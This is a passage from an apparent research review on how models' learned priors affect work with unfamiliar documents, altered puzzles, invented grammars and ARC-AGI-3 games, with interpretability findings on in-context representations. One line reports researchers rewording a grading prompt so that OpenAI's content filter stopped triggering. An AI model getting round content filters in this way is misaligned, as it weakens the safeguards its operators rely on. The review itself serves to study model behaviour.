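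The replacements had to keep the text coherent. If fourteen casualties consisted of nine injured and five dead, the new numbers had to add up too. Events kept their order, and new numbers stayed close to the old ones to avoid implausible values, such as a person living to 800. Claude Opus 4.6 drafted the templates, questions and invented names. Fifteen people checked them over about 200 hours and corrected or refined nearly half of the questions and answers.

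One fictitious document describes a place called Velanthor, and a question asks how many years after Velanthor's liberation its Sovereign Pact Stability Council was formed. The document dates these events to 1938 and 1949, so the answer is 11. OLMo 3 7B Instruct, a small model, answered 9.

The questions are of four types. Extractive questions have answers that the document states outright. Arithmetic questions require a calculation, temporal questions concern dates and durations, and inference questions require other kinds of reasoning. For each type, each document has one question whose answer changes with the replacements, one whose answer stays the same, and one that can't be answered from the document. The prompt included an instruction to use only the document.

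| Model | All questions, real documents | All questions, fictitious documents | Drop on reasoning questions whose answer changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 95.7% | 92.3% | 7.8 points |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 93.7% | 90.3% | 8.0 |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 91.8% | 88.8% | 6.6 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 90.8% | 87.7% | 7.0 |
| Qwen3.5 35B | 89.1% | 86.3% | 6.5 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 87.3% | 85.9% | 6.5 |
| OLMo 3 7B Think | 80.9% | 75.6% | 8.1 |
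| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 78.3% | 76.9% | 6.6 |
| OLMo 3 7B Instruct | 69.3% | 66.4% | 7.8 |

All nine models lost a statistically significant amount of accuracy on the reasoning questions whose answers changed. Losses were largest on inference questions, at 7 to 16 points. OLMo 3 7B Instruct had the largest loss, 15.7 points, but that estimate comes from 100 questions and has a confidence interval of 6.5 to 24.8 points, so it is a poor summary of the benchmark. Over all 1,200 tasks, the models lost between 1.3 and 5.3 points.

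Those overall losses look small partly because the scores are high. Claude Sonnet 4.6's error rate rose from 4.3% to 7.7%, making it 1.8 times as high.

### Familiarity without recall

The obvious explanation for these drops would be that the models remember the answers. Asked how long after one event another took place, a model would recall the real interval instead of calculating it. Tighidet and colleagues call this the strong parametric shortcut hypothesis, because what a model knows from training is usually called parametric knowledge.

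The hypothesis predicts that a model asked about a fictitious document will wrongly give the answer that was right for the real one. The researchers found that such errors made up 1.0% to 3.2% of the wrong answers to reasoning questions. These intrusion errors, which were the clearest sign of a prior in the cipher and riddle studies, were therefore rare here.

Replacing the names as well as the facts might hide such errors, because a model has no memorized facts about an invented name. Tighidet and colleagues therefore kept the real names and changed only the numbers and dates. A passage about Toyota with altered dates, for example, could easily lead a model to recall the real ones. Even so, the error rates in four models were between 2.0% and 3.2%.

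These percentages understate the problem somewhat because the researchers calculated a rate for each question and then averaged over all questions, counting a question as zero if the model never got it wrong. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, an average of 2.8% over 300 questions could mean that as many as 85 of its 307 wrong answers (28%) were the real-world ones. Even then, recall would not explain most of the errors. The true share is probably much lower, since reaching 28% would require all 85 to fall on a few questions that the model failed every time.

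The remaining explanation is that familiarity has a broader benefit. Someone who already knows the Apollo programme can more easily follow a dense passage about it, keep its people and missions apart, and find the relevant sentence, while still answering from the passage rather than from memory. Consistent with this, performance on extractive questions with changed answers fell for all nine models, and significantly for six, even though the document stated the answer.

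Some of the other results fit less well with the idea that unfamiliar text makes all reasoning harder. When the answer stayed the same, the documents were just as unfamiliar, but only three of the nine models did significantly worse on the reasoning questions. Remembered facts may have helped models on some real documents, where a model that misread a date could still give the right one. Losing that help would lower the score without producing wrong answers that reveal the role of memory.

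Tighidet and colleagues also counted how often each document's names appear in OLMo 3's training text, which is searchable. Documents whose names appeared more often did not show larger drops in the Think model. However, all the subjects were famous, which makes such a relationship hard to detect.

The invented words might themselves cause trouble, since a model may have to process "Velanthor" as several fragments. But this can't be the whole explanation, because on the questions with unchanged answers, Qwen3.5 35B lost 4.5 points when the researchers changed only numbers and dates. OLMo 3 7B Instruct showed the opposite pattern, losing 3.8 points from new names and almost nothing from new numbers.

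Models were slightly less accurate when documents mixed real and invented facts than when everything was invented. The researchers tested seven models on documents with 10% to 90% of the details replaced. Accuracy fell as the share of replaced details rose towards half. Six of the models were least accurate when 50% to 80% of the details were new, then recovered by 0.4 to 0.9 points when all of them were. Claude Sonnet 4.6 dropped from 95.7% to 91.9% at 80% replacement and ended at 92.3%. Partly invented documents contradict what a model has learned about real people, a conflict that fully invented documents avoid. The recovery is small enough to be chance, so it is only weak evidence that mixed documents are harder.

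More reasoning raised accuracy without closing the gap. GPT-OSS-20B lets users choose how much it reasons.

| Reasoning effort | Real documents | Fictitious documents | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 90.8% | 87.7% | 3.1 points |
| Medium | 94.3% | 89.9% | 4.4 |
| High | 92.7% | 88.3% | 4.4 |

The gap is significant at every effort level, but its changes between levels are within the margin of error. High effort also did worse than medium on both kinds of document. The two OLMo models show a similar pattern. On reasoning questions, the Think version beat the Instruct version by 15.0 points on real documents and 12.6 on fictitious ones. In the altered puzzles of the previous section, long reasoning sometimes led models back to the famous solution, but here it helped almost as much on unfamiliar text as on familiar text.

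### Whole worlds with one thing changed

Some counterfactual questions, such as what would have happened if smartphones had never caught on, have no single correct answer. A good reply has to keep to the premise while working through its consequences, and a model could easily begin to assume real-world facts that contradict it partway through.

Wang, Du and colleagues tested this in *The Illusion of What If* (August 2026) with WhatIfBench, a collection of 220 questions. They took the questions from websites such as Worldbuilding Stack Exchange, AlternateHistory and *xkcd What If*, and rewrote them in a standard form. About half concern science and technology, a third history and society, and the rest a mixture.

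Because there is no answer key, another model, GPT-5.4, graded the replies in two ways. It broke each reply into claims and listed the cause-and-effect links between them. The process score is the share of these links that GPT-5.4 judged the text to support. For the rubric score, it marked each reply from 1 to 10 on several criteria written for that question, including faithfulness to the premise. The final score is the average of the two.

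| Model | Process score | Rubric score | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 65.9 | 63.3 | 64.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 63.4 | 54.8 | 59.1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 60.4 | 52.2 | 56.3 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 55.8 | 54.5 | 55.1 |
| Qwen3-Max | 58.1 | 46.5 | 52.3 |
| GLM-5.1 | 54.1 | 49.9 | 52.0 |

Wang and colleagues measured drift from the premise among replies with a final score below 60. They used the scores and the grader's comments to label what had gone wrong, and a reply could have several labels. Among these weak replies, 14.5% of GPT-5.5's and 30.3% of Claude Opus 4.7's departed from the premise, compared with between 35% and 39% for each of the other four models. The percentages cover only weak replies, which stronger models produce less often, so drift was rarer overall than they suggest.

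In every model, missing or unsupported steps between cause and effect were more common than drift or any other problem. They appeared in 49% of GPT-5.5's weak replies and 61% of Claude's.

The benchmark therefore provides limited evidence about priors. It has no matched questions about the real world, so it can't show whether the models would explain actual events any better. Some of its grading criteria are also ones a model could not have guessed. One question asks what would have happened if American women had flown in combat in the Second World War. A sensible reply that predicted a modest military effect and a larger social one scored only 5 out of 10. Most of the lost marks were for not explaining how the policy could have come about, although the question takes the policy as given and the prompt asked only for a careful and direct answer.

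The ranking looks fairly reliable. With Claude Sonnet 5 as a second grader, the six models ranked in the same order and their final scores changed by 0.6 points on average. The high scores GPT-5.4 gave GPT-5.5 were therefore not just a bias towards a model from its own company. Human graders' scores also correlated well with the automatic ones, at 0.83, compared with 0.94 between the human graders.

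### Which gaps have closed

Leading models now answer most short counterfactual questions correctly. Wang and colleagues gave the same six models IfQA, a 2023 test whose questions ask for a brief answer under an imagined premise. GPT-5.5 scored 92.6% and Claude Opus 4.7 91.9%, and no model scored below 89%. The test accepts only answers that match the reference wording, so some answers marked wrong may be correct but worded differently. However, IfQA has been public for years, and models may have trained on it.

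Models have more room to improve on formal questions about cause and effect. On CounterBench, which specifies the variables and how they depend on one another, the six models scored between 77% and 86%. DeepSeek-V4-Pro ranked first on CounterBench but fourth on both IfQA and WhatIfBench, which suggests that handling imagined premises takes more than one skill.

Base-9 addition is harder to judge. GPT-4's score dates from 2023, before reasoning models, and is weak evidence about systems that can check each carry or run a short program. The results from Webb and colleagues suggest that access to code removes at least some failures of this type. Sums like 56 + 27 would be an easy way to test whether current models still add in base 10 by mistake when they don't have that access.

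The gap in *Baba Is You* was wide in January 2026, but the strongest models in that study, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro Preview, already have successors. For documents with invented names, recent evidence still shows a gap. The difference in scores is small, but it appeared in all nine models, at every level of reasoning effort that the researchers tried in GPT-OSS-20B, and in both models that they ran with more random sampling.

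## When the model must learn an unfamiliar system from documents or by trial

A model has much less to build on when a system is wholly unfamiliar than when one rule of a known task has changed. It may have to learn the laws of an invented country from a long document and apply them, or work out the rules of a game without instructions by seeing what each move does.

The prior can still mislead a model here by leading it to treat the new system like the most similar one it knows. But a model can also fail because a long document has so many details to keep track of, or because it explores a game badly. How the models went wrong therefore matters more than their scores.

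### Learning from documents

The main test of this kind is CL-bench, which Dou, Zhang and colleagues at Tencent and Fudan University released in February 2026. It has 1,899 tasks based on 500 "contexts", each made up of one or more documents. The average input is about 10,000 tokens. Experts spent around 20 hours writing each context and its tasks.

The experts used three kinds of material that models would not know from training. They invented some of it, such as a legal system with its own precedents for a fictional country. They altered real material, for instance by changing a scientific definition. They also chose obscure or very recent material, such as the manual for a new product. As a check, Dou and colleagues gave GPT-5.1 a sample of 1,000 tasks without the contexts. It solved 0.9% of them, according to *ContextGuard* (2026), a later paper on the same benchmark. Prior knowledge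 alone is therefore rarely enough to solve a task, though it can still lead a model to a wrong answer.

Tasks have an average of 16.6 yes-or-no criteria each, and a model solves a task only if its answer meets all of them. GPT-5.1 graded the answers. Its verdicts matched those of two other models more than 90% of the time, and people who checked a sample of 100 answers found its grading more than 90% accurate.

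Ten models, all set to reason before answering, solved 17.2% of the tasks on average. The table shows six of the models. Its last three columns give the share of failed answers with each type of error.

| Model | Tasks solved | Ignored the context | Misused the context | Format error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 23.7% | 55.3% | 61.5% | 35.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 21.1% | 56.0% | 66.0% | 40.3% |
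| GPT-5.2 | 18.1% | 59.3% | 65.4% | 33.9% |
| o3 | 17.8% | 59.7% | 65.1% | 33.0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 15.8% | 56.3% | 65.9% | 34.1% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 13.2% | 66.1% | 60.0% | 38.4% |

Dou and colleagues did not test people, so nobody knows how far these scores fall short of human performance. A careful person who had just read the same document might also miss one criterion in sixteen.

Success rates varied widely by type of task. All ten models solved more than 29% of tasks that required applying explicit laws and regulations, and GPT-5.1 solved over 40%. Most solved fewer than 15% of tasks that used a new mathematical system. The hardest of the four main categories, with an average score of 11.8%, required models to find patterns in data or reason about a simulated environment.

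### What the errors can show about priors

None of the error types in CL-bench isolates the influence of a prior. A model "ignores the context" if it answers from what it learned in training, but also if it overlooks one detail among thousands of words. The types also overlap, so each row of the table adds up to more than 100%.

One of the published examples looks more like a case of missed details than of reliance on a prior. Gemini 3 Pro was given the manual for an invented drone delivery system. A user wanted an urgent delivery of hazardous material and told the model to call force_launch_override(), a function that isn't in the manual. The model correctly refused to call it and offered an alternative, but left out the airspace request that the manual requires and never filled in the drone's number or the destination. The answer met two of its four criteria. A model relying on its prior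 would more likely have accepted the plausible function name.

All the models that Dou and colleagues discuss solved fewer tasks as the input grew longer, and Claude Opus 4.5's score fell most steeply. A longer document doesn't make a prior stronger, so this decline also suggests that the models have trouble with long inputs, although the longer contexts may contain harder tasks.

Comparing results across the three ways of creating the material could better test whether priors cause many of the failures. Altered facts contradict what a model has learned, while an invented legal system mostly does not. If priors do cause many of the failures, models should do worse on altered material than on invented material of the same length and difficulty. Dou and colleagues instead break down their main results by subject and type of task, which mixes the two kinds of material.

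Zhong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Context Learning with Self-Discovered Specification*, sorted all the criteria by what they check. About 23% concern content, or what the answer claims, 55% concern local rules about its form or procedure, and the rest were too ambiguous to classify. For example, if a 40,000-token manual describes a stream of numbered events and the user asks the model to log anything unusual, a content criterion would check whether the model notices a missing number, while a local-rule criterion would check whether it writes the exact flag the manual requires, "Sequence_Gap_Warning".

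At medium reasoning effort, GPT-5.1 met 76% of all criteria but solved only 22.6% of the tasks. It failed 281 tasks by a single criterion, and in 75% of these cases that criterion was a local rule. Zhong and colleagues conclude that most failures are near misses and that finding and applying local rules is a key bottleneck.

The paper's figures partly undercut this claim. The 281 near misses are only about a fifth of the failed tasks, and failed tasks missed about five criteria on average. GPT-5.1 also met about 77% of the criteria in the eight types of local rule that the paper lists, no worse than its result on all criteria. Many of the errors involve local rules largely because most of the criteria do.

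Another of their findings is more relevant to priors. Only 23% of the local rules could be inferred from the user's question alone, but 95.5% could be traced to the context. The question can therefore look like an ordinary request even though a rule somewhere in the manual makes it unusual. A model could fail to apply that rule either because it answered in its usual way or because it overlooked the rule in the manual.

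Zhong and colleagues then had GPT-5.1 list the local rules before answering, check its draft against the list and correct it. The lists covered 94.4% of the local rules that the benchmark tests, yet the share of tasks solved rose only to 28.1%. The rules themselves produced the gain, because rules taken from a different task lowered the score below its original level, and using the same amount of computation for general self-criticism brought no improvement. Still, the model failed most tasks despite identifying nearly all the rules. In the altered puzzles of Jang and colleagues, models also noticed the changed conditions and then failed to follow them.

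Among the types of local rule, GPT-5.1 did worst on those about role, tone and style, meeting 59% of them. Post-training gives a model a habitual tone, so a prior is a plausible cause. But only 210 of the more than 31,000 criteria are of this type. GPT-5.1 also did badly on rules about completeness (66%), where omissions are a more natural explanation than a prior.

Scores on CL-bench have risen slowly. On 24 May, The Aggregate Digest's newsletter, *AI Benchmark Digest* (2026), ranked GPT-5.4 first with 27.9% and listed Gemini 3.1 Pro at 20.8%. In October, *Ask Before You Answer* (2026) still listed the best reported result as 28.1%, which Zhong and colleagues reached with GPT-5.1. None of these figures is for GPT-6 Astra, the OpenAI model that transformed the results on unfamiliar games in September.

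Small differences between CL-bench scores may mean little. *Learning to Learn from Context* (2026) reports that the official marking prompt often triggers OpenAI's content filter. To avoid this, the researchers replaced the brackets in the prompt with a different kind, but they can't guarantee that the change didn't affect the marking.

### A grammar of meaningless symbols

Familiar words and subjects can activate a prior, so a system made of meaningless symbols is a cleaner test of whether a model can learn rules from a prompt. *RELIC* (Petty, Hu and colleagues, July 2026) gave models made-up grammars and asked them whether each grammar could produce a given string of symbols.

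A small grammar of this kind could have five rules:

- S → X Y
- X → V W
- V → t8
- W → t3
- Y → t5

An arrow means the symbol on the left can be replaced by the symbols on the right. S becomes X Y, then V W Y, and finally "t8 t3 t5". The grammar can't produce "t3 t8 t5", because no rule lets the first two symbols swap places. The test used 200 random grammars, many far larger than this one, and strings of up to 50 symbols.

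Petty and colleagues tested eight models in April and May 2025, including OpenAI's o3, o4-mini and GPT-4.1. Most did well on small grammars and short strings, which shows that they understood the task. On the larger grammars, all eight performed near chance.

Standard methods take a number of steps roughly proportional to the number of rules times the cube of the string's length. For the small grammar above, that product is 5 × 3³ = 135. For 500 rules and a 50-symbol string, it is 62.5 million, which is far too many steps to write out, so failure on the largest problems is unsurprising.

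More surprisingly, the models wrote less reasoning as the problems became harder. They tended to work through the rules on easy problems but moved towards guessing on hard ones, which Petty and colleagues call "quiet quitting". Training may have taught the models how long an answer usually is, which would also be a prior, but shorter reasoning alone doesn't prove it.

RELIC shows that a model can fail to apply an unfamiliar system even when no familiar one competes with it. The symbols in its grammars, such as "t8", have no everyday meaning. Some failures on CL-bench could have the same cause, since its tasks also require models to combine many rules. However, the models in RELIC date from early 2025, and a current model that could run code might write a short program to apply the grammar.

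### Games without instructions

In ARC-AGI-3, the model must learn by trial. The benchmark consists of 135 small turn-based games that designers made by hand for the ARC Prize Foundation. The player has a few actions with names such as ACTION3, but no instructions and no stated goal. At least two people without special training have solved each game. The benchmark measures whether the player finishes each game and how many actions it needs.

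Earlier in 2026, GPT-5.5 scored 0.43% on ARC-AGI-3 and Claude Opus 4.7 scored 0.18%. ARC Prize examined 160 recordings of the two models playing the public games in *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*. The models often misidentified an unfamiliar game as a well-known one, such as Tetris, Sokoban, Frogger or Pong, and then acted on the mistake.

The game ls20 requires the player to work with combinations of keys. In one run, GPT-5.5 mistook it for Breakout, in which the player bounces a ball off a paddle to destroy bricks. GPT-5.5 scored 0% on ls20. According to ARC Prize, the model in such runs forms a theory of the whole game from a partial visual resemblance to a familiar one, then wastes actions testing things that would matter only in the familiar game.

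More often, a model noticed correctly what an action did but couldn't work out how the game as a whole worked. In the game cd82, the player turns a bucket and dips it in paint to reproduce a target shown in the top-left corner. Claude discovered by its fourth step that one action turned the bucket, and by its sixth that another poured or dipped the paint. It never combined the two actions, and it also scored 0%. On the same game, GPT-5.5 made the other mistake, treating the paint as falling sand or as part of Flood-It, a puzzle about filling a board with one colour.

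The models also sometimes finished a level without understanding why. Claude completed the first level of ka59 in 37 actions while wrongly believing that a click teleported its character. The level was easy enough that the mistake didn't matter. The second level required the player to match shapes and push them. Claude turned its mistaken belief into a rule that it should click each target to fill it, and never recovered.

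Claude's mistake on ka59 resembles the Einstellung effect in Luchins's water-jar experiments, because the habit came from the previous level and not necessarily from training. Only the misidentifications of games are clear candidates for errors caused by a learned prior.

ARC Prize wrote a correct strategy for each game, had the coding agents Codex and Claude Code compare it with the model's recorded reasoning, and then had a person check the findings. The report doesn't give the number of runs in each category, so readers can't tell what share of the failures came from the model mistaking one game for another.

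GPT-5.5 also returned no reasoning in the normal test, which produced its official score, so ARC Prize studied it in a separate "analysis mode" meant to get it to describe more explicitly how it understood each game. This mode may have increased the number of references to Tetris and Breakout, because a model that has to describe an unfamiliar game will naturally compare it to known ones.

If a model names a familiar game, that doesn't prove the comparison determined its next move. In the game ar25, GPT-5.5 correctly identified a mirror effect, but then kept switching between descriptions of the game as Tetris, Frogger, Pong and Tower of Hanoi. The comparisons may have distracted it, or it may have made them because it didn't know how to use what it had found. Researchers could distinguish between these explanations by giving a model the same game twice, once with graphics that resemble Breakout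 and once with graphics that resemble no known game.

### GPT-6 Astra and the two harnesses

In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra reversed these results. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports a best score of 62.7% with one harness and 99.9% with another. A harness is the software that runs the test and controls what the model sees and what it keeps between moves.

With the Standard harness, a model can carry forward only the notes it writes. ARC Prize uses this harness to compare models from different companies on equal terms, and the official scores of GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 also came from it. The Provider Adapter harness uses features that a model's developer built for managing long sessions. For Astra, it keeps the model's hidden reasoning from one move to the next and compresses the conversation when it grows too long.

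| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Both columns describe the same model with the same prior, so the gap between them must come from what the model could keep between moves. When Astra kept its earlier reasoning, it hardly needed a high effort setting and scored 96.7% even with reasoning set to "none".

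GPT-5.5 also played without its previous reasoning, so some of the errors described earlier that looked like the effect of a strong prior may have been partly memory failures. A model without a record of why it rejected Tetris may well consider Tetris again. Running GPT-5.5 with an equivalent adapter would show how many of the errors were partly memory failures. But memory can't explain the whole difference between the models, because Astra also scored far higher than GPT-5.5 on the Standard harness.

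Astra's notes also differ from the running commentary of the earlier models. ARC Prize found that Astra developed its own shorthand for each game. In one game with adjustable mechanisms, it wrote "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1" to record a sequence of changes, where the first number in each step identifies a mechanism by its colour. In another, it wrote "P=(24,20), empty, facing west" to record the player's position, that the player carried nothing, and the player's direction. These notes describe the game's objects and rules without mentioning any familiar game. However, ARC Prize selected the examples, so they don't show how often Astra made comparisons to familiar games elsewhere.

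In a separate test, Astra could run code, and it wrote small programs for each game. For a maze with guards, it first wrote a pathfinding program, then added others for combat and patrolling guards. It also wrote one that compared its predictions with what happened. A check like that could have exposed Claude's false theory about clicking in ka59.

The action counts are further evidence that Astra wasted little time on wrong theories. ARC Prize had about 500 members of the public play the games, and set the baseline for each level at the median number of actions among those who completed it. With the Provider Adapter and maximum effort, Astra used fewer actions than the baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer on average. It could not have done this if it had spent many moves testing whether a game was Breakout.

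The comparison favours people in one way, because the baseline leaves out those who failed a level. ARC Prize had expected that people would still need fewer actions than AI systems even after the systems learned to finish the games.

### Were the priors overcome, or did they change?

Astra may have become better at dropping a wrong comparison once the game contradicted it. Or its training may have included so many small games with hidden rules that ARC-AGI-3 was no longer unfamiliar. Either would produce high scores and low action counts, and ARC Prize's report doesn't describe Astra's training data.

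Suitable training material existed. People and AI systems had played more than a million games of ARC-AGI-3 by the time of the earlier analysis, and some of the games are public. Astra's reported scores are for the semi-private set, so it is unlikely to have memorised the solutions. But practice on public games could still have taught it common features of these games, for instance that a picture in the corner may be the target.

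Under the second explanation, the model would still have a real ability, a broad prior about games like the one that the small networks of Raventós and colleagues gained from varied training. But that prior would have limits, and a game outside them might mislead the model again.

Astra's first moves could help decide between the explanations. Before a game has given any feedback, a player's choices can depend only on its prior and on what the screen shows. If Astra tends to choose useful actions from the start, it probably began with suitable expectations, but if it starts badly and corrects itself within a few moves, it is learning from the game. ARC Prize records every action, so researchers could make this comparison for Astra, GPT-5.5 and people.

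Games with misleading graphics would test the first explanation more directly. A model that can drop a wrong comparison should do almost as well on a game that looks like Breakout but follows different rules as on a game that looks like nothing familiar. The contradictory levels of *Baba Is You* were such a test. Rerunning them with Astra would be informative, though its training could have included *Baba Is You* as well.

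Researchers could also test Astra on games with random events or changing goals. In every ARC-AGI-3 game, the same action in the same situation always has the same result, and the goal is fixed, so these tests would show whether Astra's success depends on that format. ARC Prize points out that the real world is more complex and open-ended, and does not claim that Astra has general intelligence. OpenAI could provide the strongest evidence by testing versions of the model from before and after any training on games.

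### When an agent prefers a famous name

An agent is a model that carries out a task over several steps, usually with the help of other software. In practical work, the unfamiliar part of a task can be as small as the name of a service. *PRECEPT* (Shahmansoori, 2026) tested agents on simulated jobs where the right choice depended on arbitrary rules that the agents could learn only from experience.

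One task was to connect business software when the usual connection failed. Of the 15 options, only "salesforce-backup" and "hubspot-v2" were correct, while the famous names on their own, Salesforce and HubSpot, were wrong. Another task, booking flights, had 20 options with meaningless codes such as "DL-123", of which two or three were correct.

Three kinds of agent, all using OpenAI's small model GPT-4o-mini, attempted these jobs. Full Reflexion and ExpeL store their lessons as ordinary text, which the model rereads before choosing. PRECEPT, which Shahmansoori designed, stores each lesson as an exact rule. When the conditions match, a program looks up the answer, so the model doesn't have to choose.

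| Agent | Software, first try | Software, after retries | Flights, first try | Flights, after retries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRECEPT | 80.0% | 83.3% | 94.1% | 99.4% |
| ExpeL | 43.3% | 46.7% | 90.0% | 98.8% |
| Full Reflexion | 36.7% | 41.7% | 51.8% | 94.7% |

In the logs, on tasks that required "salesforce-backup", Full Reflexion chose "salesforce" on all five attempts. ExpeL named the correct variant in its written reasoning but still gave the plain brand name as its final answer. Shahmansoori attributes both errors to the model's prior about famous brands.

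The retries are better evidence for this than the first attempts. Full Reflexion also did poorly at first on flights, where no brand could mislead it, but repeated attempts raised its score there from 51.8% to 94.7%. On the software job, they added only 5 points. An agent that was just guessing should have gained more from four extra attempts.

Another possible explanation is that the model shortened a long name rather than defaulting to a familiar brand. The two jobs also differ in their rules and feedback, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of the famous name. In some runs, the model didn't use its stored lessons or stopped using them after a few attempts, which would cause failures even without a famous name. Replacing "salesforce" with an invented name, and "salesforce-backup" with that same name plus "-backup", would distinguish a bias toward brands from a tendency to drop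 suffixes.

*Incumbent Advantage* (2026) found a much weaker preference in shopping recommendations. Language models chose between a real brand and a fictional one, using product details in the prompt. When the fictional brand had the better specifications, the models recommended the real one in only 1.7% to 4.6% of cases, depending on the type of product. The paper concludes that brand names decide the choice only when the products look equally good.

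These results are compatible if the strength of the evidence matters. Better specifications give a model an obvious reason to choose the unknown brand. In Shahmansoori's software job, the correct answer was arbitrary, so only a stored lesson favoured "salesforce-backup" over "salesforce". If this explains the difference, an agent should make the error less often when the lesson also gives a reason, such as that the main Salesforce connection is down.

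## What happens inside the network

When a model gets an unfamiliar task wrong, it may have failed to detect that the task changed, detected the change but not used it, or computed the new answer but given the familiar one a higher probability. Researchers have begun to distinguish these cases by reading and altering models' internal numbers, mostly in small models with published parameters.

### Representations, heads and interventions

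A transformer turns each token into a vector of hundreds or thousands of numbers and passes it through a stack of layers, each of which adds to the vector. The vector at a given layer is the token's hidden representation, and it comes to reflect the surrounding text as well as the token itself. At the last layer, the final token's vector determines the probability of each possible next token.

Attention heads move information between tokens. A head gives each earlier token a weight and adds information from the heavily weighted ones to the current token's vector. Pythia 6.9B, an open model, has 32 layers with 32 heads each. The layers also contain feed-forward blocks, which process each token separately.

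Researchers can sometimes read information from these vectors that the model may not use. To test whether the model uses it, they intervene in the network. In activation patching, they run the model on two prompts and insert a head's output from the first run into the second. If the second answer changes to match the first, that head affects the answer. In ablation, they remove a head's contribution or replace it with an uninformative one.

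### Words that take on a new order

Park, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *ICLR*, tested whether a prompt can change how a network represents familiar words. They placed 16 unrelated words, such as "apple", "sand" and "math", at random on a hidden 4-by-4 grid. They then moved repeatedly from one word to a random neighbour, recording each word they reached. Llama 3.1 8B received only this sequence of words and had to continue it. They measured accuracy as the total probability the model assigned to neighbours of the last word.

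Park and colleagues averaged each word's vectors over its recent appearances and plotted the averages along their first two principal components, the directions in which they varied most. As the string grew longer, the layout of the averages came to resemble the hidden grid. The researchers also placed words on a ring. In layer 6, "apple" and "orange" were close together, as their meanings would suggest. By layer 26, they were on nearly opposite sides, matching their positions on the ring.

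To measure the match without relying on plots, Park and colleagues used the Dirichlet energy:

E = Σ A_ij ‖h_i − h_j‖²

Here h_i is the average vector of word i, and A_ij is 1 if words i and j are neighbours on the hidden graph and 0 otherwise. The sum runs over all ordered pairs, so each link counts twice. Energy is low when neighbouring words have similar vectors.

Suppose three words are linked in a line in the order apple, sand, bird, and each vector is a single number. If apple is 0, sand is 2 and bird is 1, the squared differences along the two links are 4 and 1, and the energy is twice their sum, or 10. If sand and bird swap values, both squared differences are 1 and the energy falls to 4. The energy would be zero if every word had the same vector, but Park and colleagues got similar results after rescaling the vectors to rule this out.

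In Llama, the energy reached its minimum shortly before accuracy began to rise quickly. This order suggests that the network finds the structure before using it, but the timing is only a correlation.

Language models already represent the days of the week in a circle, so the days can be used to test how a learned prior affects adaptation. Park and colleagues shuffled the days into a new ring and gave Llama pairs of neighbours from it. At first the model predicted neighbours from the ordinary week. Those predictions quickly became less common, and with more pairs the model came to follow the new ring. However, the ordinary week still occupied the first two principal components of the model's internal representations, and the new ring appeared in the third and fourth.

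In a small intervention on the rings and grids of unrelated words, Park and colleagues changed the last word's first two components to match those of another word, which in effect moved it to that word's place on the map. The model's top prediction was then a neighbour of the new place in 61% of ring trials and 57% of grid trials, compared with 20% and 17% without the change. Changing three components raised the figures to 77% and 68%. The positions have some effect on the answer, though Park and colleagues call the method rudimentary and the causal link incomplete.

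### Mapping or copying

A model could also continue the walk without a map of the grid. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) had described induction heads, which are attention heads that repeat earlier word pairs. If "sand" followed "apple" earlier in the text, an induction head makes "sand" more likely the next time "apple" appears. Any two consecutive words in the walk are neighbours on the grid, so repeating an earlier step always gives a valid answer.

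Arditi (2026), in *In-context learning of representations can be explained by induction circuits*, argues that Llama performs the task by copying, using induction circuits. Ablating the heads in these circuits substantially degraded graph tracing, which is direct evidence that the model relies on them. Copying could also produce the map, in which neighbouring words have similar vectors. Induction heads depend on other heads that add a trace of the preceding word to each word's vector. Averaging a word's vectors over a long walk combines the traces of its neighbours, which makes the vectors of neighbouring words similar.

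Park and colleagues considered whether copying could explain Llama's accuracy. If a model could name a neighbour of any word that had already appeared once in the prompt, its accuracy with n words after a prompt of length l would be about 1 − ((n − 1)/n)^l. For 25 words, this reaches 87% after 50 tokens. Llama's accuracy instead rose slowly and then faster, fitting neither this curve nor a version that required each word to appear twice. This rules out perfect copying, but a pair may have to appear several times before real induction heads have much influence.

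In *Belief or Circuitry?*, Kowalyshyn, Duggan and colleagues (2026) looked for evidence of both copying and a representation of the overall structure by mixing walks on a grid with walks on a ring. When the two graphs used the same 16 words and each supplied half the text, Llama 3.1 8B encoded both graphs at once, along separate directions. The researchers argue that copying would have blended the two graphs, and conclude that the two mechanisms work side by side.

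Their interventions give this conclusion mixed support. They took the final token's vector from a grid prompt and inserted it into a ring prompt that ended in the same word. In late layers, this transferred nearly all of the preference for grid neighbours, even for pairs that never occurred together in the ring prompt. But a late vector already contains most of the finished prediction, and the model could have made that prediction by copying the pairs from the grid prompt.

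Steering is better evidence for a general representation of the graph. Kowalyshyn and colleagues added the average difference between grid and ring vectors to new ring prompts, which recovered 45% of the difference between grid and ring predictions. A random vector of the same length and a vector computed from mislabelled prompts each had almost no effect. However, they also measured Dirichlet energy, adjusted for the overall spread of the vectors, which should fall as the network learns the graph. It rose from 0.785 with short prompts to 0.828 with long ones, though this change was within the margin of error.

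### Encoded but hard to use

In *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context* (February 2026), Lepori, Linzen and colleagues asked whether models can use such a map for anything else. They tested Google's Gemma 3 with 4, 12 and 27 billion parameters, and OLMo 2 13B. They arranged the words on grids or lines of 16 or 25 positions. As in the earlier study, the models' hidden representations came to reflect these arrangements.

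The first test measured the effect of a short delay between the walk and the answer. In one version, the walk began the model's own reply, and the model continued it. In the other, the walk was in the user's message, so a few formatting tokens separated its last word from the answer. The models reliably named a valid next word when they continued the walk but struggled after the delay, and a longer walk did not help. Their representations matched the hidden arrangement about equally well in both versions.

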